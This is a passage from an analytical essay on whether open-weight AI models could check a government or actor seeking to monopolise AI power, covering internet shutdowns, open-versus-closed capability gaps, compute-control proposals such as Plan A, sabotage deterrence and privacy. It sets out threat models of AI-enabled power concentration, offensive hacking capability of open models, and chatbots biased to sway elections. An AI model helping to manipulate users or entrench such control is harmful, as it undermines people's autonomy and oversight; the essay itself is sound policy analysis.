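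People who share computing lose even more. Someone with an old laptop might normally connect to a friend's server to run a much larger model. That still works inside a building with its own network, but not across a city whose connections are down. If the domestic network stays up, people can share computing within the country, but the government may be able to see who connects to whom.

An opposition movement that loses network access is probably hurt most by losing contact with other people. An isolated doctor can still get most of the benefit of a local model by asking it about drug interactions, but a newspaper that uses the same model to write an article can't receive reports from other cities or publish the result online. New copies of the model also spread more slowly. If every owner gave a copy by hand to one new person each week, the number of copies would grow a thousandfold in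 ten weeks, compared with about a week online.

### What cutting the network costs the consolidator

A rich consolidator would lose much more from a shutdown than Iran. American economic output is about $30 trillion a year, and roughly a tenth of it comes from the digital economy. By Factnameh's method, a complete American shutdown would cost about $8 billion a day, or $715 billion over 87 days. The real cost could be much higher, because hospitals, banks and supermarkets would struggle to operate. The consolidator would also lose most of the customers for its own AI, although private links could keep data centres and government offices connected.

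The damage grows the longer a shutdown lasts. During the January blackout, Iran's government said many online businesses couldn't survive more than three weeks without a connection, according to SBS. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* notes that narrower filtering can be expensive too, since blocking VPNs and encrypted web traffic can disrupt company payments, email and secure logins.

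A consolidator that only wants to stop people from using foreign AI would therefore do better to start by blocking chatbots and model hubs. This would cost far less than a shutdown, but determined users could get past it. According to Vesti.az, Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice-president, complained in September 2026 that filtering had weakened the state's control over security because so many people used VPNs. He had political reasons to criticise the restrictions, but any government that wants to watch its citizens' traffic faces the same problem.

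Lists of approved services are a compromise between cheap blocks that people can get around and shutdowns that ruin businesses. If the services on a list preserved three quarters of the internet's economic value, a figure invented for illustration, Iran's daily loss would fall from $40 million to $10 million. A government willing to lose $3.5 billion could then keep the restrictions for 350 days instead of 87. Russia's experience suggests that a list can make restrictions much easier to sustain.

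Governments can also approve people instead of sites. Before the long shutdown, a trial at Tehran's Chamber of Commerce gave businesses international access if applicants proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection. This keeps useful companies online and makes their traffic easy to trace. But it gives thousands of people connections they could share or resell, and creates resentment among everyone else.

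Both kinds of list will be incomplete. Officials can easily approve a bank but overlook the foreign service that sends its login codes. They can fix such mistakes over time, and AI could help them find the connections that each business needs. A consolidator could approve only its own AI. Most companies could then keep working, while people with independent models might remain cut off from new weights, foreign services and one another for years.

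## Whether an ageing open model still limits the leader's power

Even if people keep their weights, enough chips to run them and some way to avoid getting caught, their models may no longer limit the consolidator's power. The fourth premise of the durability argument would then fail. A copy of a model may survive for decades without changing, while the consolidator's own AI improves every few months.

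How much a model's age matters depends on what it is used for. A model's absolute usefulness is what it can do for its owner, such as translating a document or writing a program, and it doesn't decline when someone else builds a better model. Its relative weight is what it lets the owner do against someone who has a better model, and that can fall to almost nothing even though the model itself hasn't changed. A chess program from 2005 still beats nearly everyone who plays against it, but it loses nearly every game to a modern program.

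### What a counterweight would have to do

An old model's ability to keep information available depends mostly on how useful it is in absolute terms. If someone asks it to explain a law or translate a foreign newspaper, the consolidator's better AI doesn't make the answer worse. The main exception is forgery. If the consolidator can fake documents and videos that an old model can't tell from real ones, the model will become less helpful each year.

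An independent economy doesn't need open models to match the leader's either. *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares people who own their AI to free yeomen (farmers who owned their land) and everyone else to corporate serfs. A yeoman's farm gave him some independence even though it was much smaller than the lord's.

A plumber could therefore do the accounts with an old open model for years. A software company would have more trouble relying on one if its competitors used the consolidator's AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than about eight hours, but that open models reach longer tasks about four months after closed ones. If no new open models appeared, the range of work that only the consolidator's AI could do would keep growing.

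Investors may also see open and closed models differently. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that long-term American bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the typical open release. Perhaps investors expect the gains from each to go to different people, but he allows for several other explanations, and 47 releases are too few to show which is right.

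Defending computers is much more like chess. Attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws, and an attacker may need only one that the defender missed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Defenders with the same model could also look for flaws, but they would have to get the fixes onto everyone's computers in time.

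The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Both are talking about criminals, but a hospital facing a consolidator would also have a weaker model than its attacker.

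An old model can write leaflets, translate messages and plan deliveries well enough to help organise an opposition. But whether it can help hide those plans from an AI that reads everyone's messages depends on how capable it is compared with that AI, and an old model may not recognise patterns that a newer one would notice.

Opponents might also try to deter the consolidator by threatening harm, such as attacks on its power grid. They could do this without matching its power, just as a country with a few nuclear weapons can deter one with thousands. If 1,000 groups each had a 1% chance per year of getting through the consolidator's defences, at least one would almost certainly succeed each year. But if better AI reduced each group's annual chance to one in 10,000, the chance that any succeeded would fall below 10%. People in hiding would also find it hard to make credible threats without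 revealing themselves. Few supporters of open models would want this kind of deterrence anyway, since a model that lets a thousand dissident groups threaten a city would let criminals do so too.

### How far open models trail now

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best general measure of the gap between open and closed models, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points). Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight months apart. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so open models had fallen slightly further behind.

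The four-month lag depends on a lenient rule. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher would increase the lag to six months.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, but not so easily on private ones. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. V4 matched models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but CAISI included private tests and found it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* reports a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a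 lag of 8–10 months on private ones and 4–6 months on public ones. People who depended on an open model during a crackdown would often give it unfamiliar problems, so the longer estimates are probably more relevant to them.

Easy tests also hide differences, because once open and closed models both get nearly everything right, the test can't show which is better. V4 scored 90% on a set of hard science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only about 32% on CAISI's difficult hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks to compare models over many years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

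The gap also differs between skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that they have to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On one simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer of those tests. AISI had measured lags of 6–10 months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up at hacking while falling slightly further behind on Epoch AI's general index.

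In August, the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both on a test of exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several cyber tests and placed GLM-5.3 6–7 months behind in October.

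More recent estimates of the lag are mostly shorter, although any estimate can change as soon as someone releases a new model. Hugging Face put the lag at two to five months in its autumn report, published on 1 December. Two days later, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

These figures all compare released models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and says both very likely have far better models internally. A consolidator would use its best internal model, so its real lead could be several months longer than any of these figures.

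### Two years without a new open model

Now suppose a consolidator stops all new open releases. Epoch AI finds that the best closed models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the previous generation of models. If the gap starts at 8 points and the leader gains *r* points a year, the gap after *t* years is:

gap = 8 + *r* × *t*

At 14 points a year, the gap grows from 8 points to 36 in two years, which is the gap between the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and Fable 5. The table also shows the gap at the older, slower rate and at 28 points a year, which assumes that AI doubles the speed of research.

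| Leader's gain per year | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years | Two-year gap is similar to the distance from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 14 | 20 | o1 (December 2024) to Fable 5 |
| 14 points | 22 | 36 | GPT-4 (March 2023) to Fable 5 |
| 28 points | 36 | 64 | Llama 2-7B (July 2023) to Fable 5 |

The starting gap makes little difference. Mozilla put it at only five points on 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3. If a freeze had begun then, the gap would still have grown to 33 points in two years at the middle rate.

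Expressing these gaps in months can be misleading, because the number of months depends on the rate of progress used to convert them. Eight points is about 16 months of progress at 6 points a year, 7 months at 14 and less than 4 months at 28. After the two-year freeze, dividing each gap by the leader's current rate gives 40, 31 and 27 months. The fastest leader would therefore seem to have the smallest lead, even though its lead in points is the largest.

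Hacking ability may be growing even faster. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. Over a two-year freeze, the length of tasks the leader's AI could handle would grow eightfold at the earlier rate and about 34-fold at the newer one.

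Any of these rates could change, and a gap in points doesn't measure power, because the same gap matters far more for defending a network than for translating a newspaper.

### Improving a model after its release

Owners of a frozen model could still train it further, give it better tools and instructions, or run it more cheaply.

Further training can greatly improve an existing base model. DeepSeek made R1 in January 2025 by training the base version of an existing model, V3, to reason through problems. V3 scored 133 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scored 140. An updated R1, built on the same base, reached 142 that May. A gain of 9 points would reduce the two-year gap from 36 points to 27, a reduction equal to about eight months of the leader's progress. Z.ai also built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to Interconnects, the large improvement came entirely from additional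 training.

But Z.ai had a skilled team, a large collection of practice tasks and plenty of chips. A hidden group might manage something smaller. In early 2025, a Stanford-led team made a model with 32 billion weights much better at mathematics by training it on 1,000 worked examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. But Google's Gemini had written the examples, so people cut off from stronger models would have to write their own or use ones they had already saved.

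Letting a model work for longer also helps. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the task length at which GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when it was allowed up to 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed. The study also found that this length doubled about every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the gain from the extra tokens was equivalent to about ten months of progress. Better tools, such as a program that lets the model test its own code, can add more. The leader can use all these methods too, and has more chips to run them on.

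Better software can make a model run more efficiently without changing its weights. For example, a small model can draft several tokens for the large model to check at once, which is faster than having the large model write each one. Owners can then get more answers from the chips they have left.

Most of the fall in AI prices has come from people switching to newer models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier. Only people who downloaded the new small models benefited. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI's figures show that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

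Suppose the cost of a given ability falls tenfold in a year, and better software for existing models accounts for a halving. New models must then account for the other factor of five. People with only frozen models would see the cost halve rather than fall tenfold.

### A million people against one stronger AI

If a million people with today's best open model, Kimi K3, faced one actor with far stronger AI, they would have to share copies or use smaller models. Kimi K3 has about three times as many weights as GLM-5.3, which has 750 billion, so even at 4 bits per weight each copy needs about 15 H100s. A million copies would need about 15 million H100s, equivalent to three quarters of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

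Still, having many users can partly make up for a weaker model. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If K3's attempts are independent, ten of them have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), about the same as one attempt by either of those models. A million people also know about different software, languages and places, so they might notice problems that thousands of identical copies of one AI would miss.

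Opponents would also have less to do. A consolidator has to protect its data centres, run its economy and watch its own officials at the same time, with chips that are already in demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that the world's demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the supply only three- or fourfold. Opponents can concentrate on a smaller task, such as keeping a newspaper running or protecting a few hundred computers. They can also disconnect their most important machines and keep paper records, which even the most skilled hacker can't reach.

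However, some tasks may be entirely beyond the weaker model. In another test, the two institutes gave models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable closed models managed to run code of their choice, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. If K3's true chance is 1% per attempt, a hundred attempts will probably produce a success, but if it is zero, more attempts won't help. Even when an attempt succeeds, someone has to recognise the right answer among the failures, which is easy for a program that either works or doesn't but much harder for a political strategy.

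A small lead in research could also compound. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, or 7 points at the current rate, when its AI becomes good enough to triple the speed of its research. It gains 21 points in the six months before its rival reaches the same level. The rival then speeds up as well, so it remains six months behind, but the gap is now 21 points. Under a freeze, the rival never reaches that level, and the gap grows by 42 points a year.

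This may exaggerate what AI can do for research. Experiments need chips, which can stay scarce however clever the researchers are, and new ideas may get harder to find. Mozilla also estimates that open models have been improving faster than closed ones, with the length of tasks they can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. But catching up at that rate requires new open models, which the consolidator would stop.

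*Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that the six-month lead of closed AIs will limit the danger from a hostile open AI, provided the closed AIs are on humanity's side, because they would have time to warn people and prepare. This reasoning also works against the million people here, because if six months is enough to contain a dangerous open AI, it might also be enough for a consolidator to contain a helpful one.

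The outcome therefore depends on whether people using old models have to defeat the consolidator's AI. A million of them might well preserve some private life and independent business for years, but they would be much less likely to win a direct contest, such as keeping that AI out of a network the consolidator was determined to enter.

### Who is delayed when developers withhold weights

The people with the fewest alternatives lose most when a developer doesn't publish a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes this precise by comparing sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with ordinary defenders. Each group eventually gets an adequate substitute through theft, a foreign release or some other route. The chance that group *i* has one by time *t* is:

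1 − e^(−λᵢt)

Here λᵢ is the group's rate of finding substitutes, and the average wait is 1/λᵢ. The paper's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model at the start would have also given access to the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders.

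The paper doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything. Opportunistic criminals, who have almost no other route to such a model, would gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Each of the paper's four release policies is best under some of the assumptions it tests. The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how long these groups wait.

The calculation assumes that each group's rate is constant and that the groups' luck is independent. Neither assumption would hold under a consolidator, which could close most of the public's routes at the same time. If that reduced the public's rate from 0.70 to 0.10, the average wait would rise from 17 months to ten years. The consolidator wouldn't have to wait, because it would already have something better.

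The paper also treats access as all or nothing, so it assumes that an adequate substitute stays adequate. This assumption is reasonable for translating documents, but much less so for defending computers against an attacker who improves every month. The paper's measure of harm allows large gaps in capability to do disproportionately more damage than small ones. If they do, a 36-point gap could be far more than four and a half times as harmful as today's 8-point gap, and publishing one good model before a freeze would protect people much less than continuing to publish new ones.

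## How far a consolidator's reach extends

A consolidator can use its tools only where people obey its orders or fear its weapons. The same surveillance software and chip controls could belong to a government that dominates one country, to two powers acting together, or to an actor that dominates the world, but the number of machines and people out of reach would be very different in each case.

### One government at home

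The American government has the most leverage, because it can give orders to the developers of the leading hosted models and to the companies that own most of the world's AI compute. But about 5.6 million H100-equivalents were probably outside its territory at the end of 2025, and it has no authority over Chinese developers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* explains that China, constrained largely by American export controls, has concentrated on spreading cheap, near-frontier open-weight models.

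China's rulers could stop most of the leading open releases, but they couldn't make American companies withdraw hosted models from other countries. Governments outside China and the United States control little of the supply of either kind of model, but they can still cut off their own citizens, as Iran did.

Foreign rivals could make it harder for a consolidator to restrict AI even within its own borders. They could publish more models, serve the consolidator's citizens through VPNs and satellite links, or send in files on memory sticks. This would take few resources, and a government that wanted to weaken the consolidator might do it even while restricting AI among its own people.

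### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could also threaten to attack. A 2025 theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), holds that AI puts great powers in a position similar to nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, they can sabotage its AI projects. They might begin with secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then move on to attacking power stations or bombing data centres. The theory predicts that a state expecting such attacks would hold back. It also holds that states should keep this arrangement stable by making clear in advance how attacks would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside.

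The threat might deter a bid for world domination. It would do much less for people whose own government was taking away their AI, because a rival state has little reason to risk war over that. The rival might even welcome the restrictions, since a country that restricts its own companies may fall behind. MAIM's proponents don't intend it to protect broad access, either. They also want governments to track high-end chips to keep them from terrorists, and those records would be very useful to a consolidator.

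Sabotage also delays a consolidator only for a limited time. Suppose an attack destroys half of its compute, and the rest grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock recently did. The consolidator would regain its original amount of compute in about nine months. Its rivals would have to keep attacking, and each attack could start a war.

States would also have to know when to attack. In a debate with the AI Futures Project, a critic pointed out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas the warning sign for AI might be a panel of experts agreeing that a rival was about to pull far ahead. AI experts rarely agree about such things, so states might attack without good reason or wait too long.

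### Two powers acting together

If the United States and China acted together, they would control about 82% of the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022, leaving roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents in other countries. They could also put heavy pressure on the Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean companies that the rest of the world needs for new chips.

Writers disagree about whether anyone else could then build competitive AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers", meaning capable countries other than the two giants, could produce frontier models. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks no other country can do much with AI. The existing supply of chips supports the *Blueprint*'s view. If the bridge powers gathered a twentieth of the remaining chips, and each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second,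 then in a little over two weeks they could do 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold for the Biden administration's export controls on models.

But many of those chips belong to American companies, and the partnership would need new ones to keep up. The two powers could let it train one good model and then cut off its supply of chips. Its best chance would be to stockpile chips and build a working organisation before the two powers reached an agreement.

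The two most complete public designs for controlling the world's compute both depend on cooperation between the United States and China. They are meant to prevent a catastrophe, not to entrench a ruler, but they are good evidence of what two determined governments might be able to do.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander, who helped write it, explains how the delay works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. The governments also trace existing chips through sales records, and the project expects them to find 98.5%. The chips then go to registered data centres, and each country's auditors can inspect the other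 country's centres.

The equipment for checking what the chips are computing isn't ready, but Alexander thinks it would take only a year or two to develop. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, estimates that about 99% of relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. He expects the first monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion, a small fraction of what the data centres cost.

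The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of hardware. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million. That is nearly twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and enough to run 375,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. But the main concern in the scenario is one government hiding chips from another. An underground movement would probably hide much less.

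Plan A would not require a licence for a phone or laptop. If production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments might cap it through tradable permits or require new designs that can't train AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, the two countries would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search for existing copies.

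To make up for this, Plan A includes measures meant to spread power. Developers would have to publish their research, so that any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. All developers would work under the same ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments would raise gradually. Smaller countries would get a share of compute in return for joining. The AI Futures Project envisions dozens of companies catching up to the frontier. Its more detailed prediction, which Alexander reports, is that in 2035 about ten companies across three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute each.

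If ten companies offered up-to-date models but none could give out the weights, that would be a real obstacle to any one company or government that wanted to dominate. It would help individuals less, since anyone who wanted to use an up-to-date model privately would have to trust one of the ten companies.

### The 2025 treaty proposal

A November 2025 draft international agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence is more restrictive. It would require owners to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. It would ban training that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, or more than 10²³ for further training of an existing model. Developers would have to declare training above 10²² and accept monitoring.

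These limits are low. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Llama 3.1 405B, almost 40 times the maximum of 10²⁴. The chip and training limits also reinforce each other. At 400 trillion useful calculations a second per chip, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, although it would pass 10²² in 18 days.

Governments would check compliance by tracking chips from the factory, inspecting registered sites and verifying what their chips were doing. The draft would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier to hide. Governments can't detect such research by counting chips, so they would need intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. The drafters think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they accept that better training methods could weaken it.

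### What both designs leave alone

Both designs mainly restrict the development of more powerful AI, so they leave much existing AI in place. The treaty would preserve access to current applications. Someone could even run Kimi K3, today's best open model, without registering, because a compressed copy needs about 15 H100s, which is under the treaty's chip limit. Neither design requires police to search home computers for models.

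A consolidator might not need to go further if its own AI kept improving, because old models would fall behind. Both designs would slow this by limiting the leading powers too, but a ruler who borrowed their methods would presumably drop those limits.

A ruler could also leave out much of Plan A's elaborate inspection system, which is needed because the United States and China don't trust each other. A government that only wanted to control its own companies wouldn't have to prove anything to a foreign rival, and could start with its tax inspectors and police.

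### Whether the partnership would last

In a two-power arrangement, neither partner's control extends to the other's data centres. Plan A deals with this through mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy computing capacity that the other has added since the deal. 80,000 Hours describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's chips, or each could build its new data centres in a third country where its rival could destroy them without bloodshed. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

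This would discourage either partner from cheating, but it would also make the deal risky to sign. The critic who debated the AI Futures Project noted that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before one side threatens to wreck the other's economy. A country that depended less on AI might gain by triggering the destruction. Kokotajlo replied that his team had deliberately left the rules loose and would welcome a better system, and that the deal would still be better than no agreement.

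Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who proposed the plan individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of the deal lasting 20 years without either happening would be 0.52², or 27%. Arms control has a similarly mixed record. Alexander mentions that the START treaties lasted for decades before they lapsed, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

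Two rulers who wanted to keep AI from their own populations might cooperate for longer, since each would gain at home whatever the other did. But they would still be rivals, and if they fell out, either could publish a powerful model to make trouble for the other. Nobody could recall the model, even if the two later reconciled.

### One world-dominant actor

An actor that dominated the world could give orders to TSMC, ASML, Huawei and every large cloud company. Deterrence by sabotage would fail unless some government had kept enough weapons to make a threat.

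The things outside a consolidator's control would be scattered and mostly small, such as chips that owners had hidden, offline computers, and files on disks. The most important gap in its control might be within its own organisation, where engineers could copy weights, local officials could sell exemptions, and generals could want an AI system that obeyed only them.

Military dominance also doesn't provide a police force in every town. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies recommended at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents. For 8 billion people, that would be 160 million, compared with roughly 20 million full-time soldiers worldwide. A consolidator without huge numbers of robots would have to rely on local governments, and some might put as little effort into enforcing an AI ban as many American states put into enforcing Prohibition.

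Some machines would be hard to supervise even with complete cooperation. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects both technical and political barriers to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. A world-dominant actor could override the political barriers but would still have to work out what was running on millions of drones, cars and robots.

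A consolidator's reach could shrink as technology improves. Alexander warns that once people can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, no verification deal will work, because anyone might have a few hidden machines. He thinks completely stopping that progress could require measures that look authoritarian. A ruler who dominated the world would probably object to those measures less than he does.

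### The dispute over intrusion

Some critics think that controlling compute on this scale would itself create the conditions for a dictatorship. An expert on AI workloads who advised the American government on chip export controls argues this by comparing chips with uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless uses, so to stop only the dangerous ones, the authorities would have to know what everyone was doing with their chips.

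He spent months looking for a way to identify excessively risky uses without invading the privacy of other users, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. He still supports some export controls and identity checks on chip buyers. But he thinks whoever ran a stricter system could use it to stay in power permanently, and that this danger is probably greater than the one the system would prevent. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who are more sympathetic to governing compute, also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and centralise power.

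In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answers general criticism of Plan A by comparing its rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, which annoys them but hasn't produced a police state. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in America. He adds that the Trump administration introduced several strict checks on chip customers in January 2026 without much protest.

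This is a good answer about factories and large data centres, because a government can count chips without reading anyone's messages. It is less convincing about what people do with the chips. In Alexander's own example, pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. An equivalent record for AI would include people's medical worries, business plans and political opinions.

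Plan A tries to protect some of this information by requiring certain services to delete users' questions and answers. But the critic in the debate with the AI Futures Project says the plan caps the computing power for fully private consumer use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Services with partial protection could use up to 100 million, and those with none could use up to 100 billion. At those limits, fully private use would get about one millionth of the total computing power. He also argues that governments could drop the privacy rules without affecting the rest of the agreement.

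Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. This concession is important because it suggests that the two measures most useful to a consolidator aren't essential to preventing a catastrophe. He also asked whether surveillance would be any less dangerous if a few companies raced ahead in secret. It might not be, but that argument is about which path is worse, and it doesn't make the privacy rules harder to remove.

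Alexander's more worrying concession is that a less idealistic government could ban open weights without ever requiring companies to share their research. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and he expects them to obey. Both measures could pass as ordinary safety policy. Critics and supporters of Plan A might therefore agree to test any real proposal by whether the parts that spread power take effect before the parts that concentrate it.

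### Slow tools and short leads

Some of a consolidator's tools work within hours, but others would take longer than its lead might last.

| Measure | Approximate time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hosted models | Hours | The Fable shutdown |
| Cutting a country's network | Hours | Iran in January 2026 |
| Preparing to monitor large data centres | 1–2 years | Alexander's estimate for Plan A |
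| Putting off-switches in most chips | 5½–8 years | Ansari's estimates |
| Waiting for half of existing chips to fail | 7–23 years | Failure rates of 9% and 3% a year |

The best open models are currently about four to six months behind the best closed ones. If a consolidator had an eight-month lead and needed 18 months to bring data centres under control, its rivals would reach the level it started from ten months before it finished. It would still be ahead if it had kept improving, but its rivals might by then be strong enough to resist.

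A consolidator could avoid this problem by using the quick tools to hold back rivals while the slow ones take effect. An American ruler could order cloud companies to cut off rival developers on the first day, then take years to deal with smaller owners. Foreign developers wouldn't have to stop, so timing is a much bigger problem for one government than for two powers or a world-dominant actor. Very fast progress could also lengthen the lead. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before most of the slow tools could be ready.

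Slow measures also give their targets time to prepare. Chinese companies stockpiled memory before American controls took effect, and opponents of a consolidator could buy chips, download models and move people abroad. But in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimated that even a competent government that diverted chips in advance would have about 30 times less compute than the leading developers had before the deal. He gave such a government about a 10% chance of secretly building AI better than top human experts before 2040. Keeping a newspaper or an opposition party running would require far less compute than building such an AI.

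### Why supervised access may be more attractive than abolition

Abolishing AI would become more disruptive as the economy came to depend on it. In the Plan A scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Those predictions may greatly overstate the change. But if anything like them came true, a ruler who switched off AI would have to find people to run farms, hospitals and power stations at short notice.

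A ruler who gave up AI would also fall behind any foreign rivals that kept it. Suppose two economies are the same size, one gives up AI and stops growing, and the other doubles every year. After three years the first would be an eighth the size of the second. Two powers could avoid this by restricting AI together, and a world-dominant actor would have no rivals to fall behind. The actor best able to bear the loss of AI would therefore also have the least to fear from other people's AI.

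Supervised access, like the staged return of Mythos, would let a consolidator keep most of the economic benefits. People could use capable models for approved work, but only through data centres it controlled. It could read their requests, remove abilities that threatened it and cut off anyone who caused trouble. It could also influence what the models told them. Kokotajlo worries that companies could swing elections through chatbot biases too subtle to detect. A ruler who controlled all the chatbots would have an even better opportunity to influence people this way.

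Most people would also have little reason to break the rules. But supervision would be harder to maintain than a ban in one respect, because every engineer, doctor and official with access to a capable model could try to misuse it. Supervisors would have to recognise a dangerous request among billions of ordinary ones. Blocking too many requests would hurt the economy, while blocking too few would let opponents use the consolidator's own AI to plan against it.
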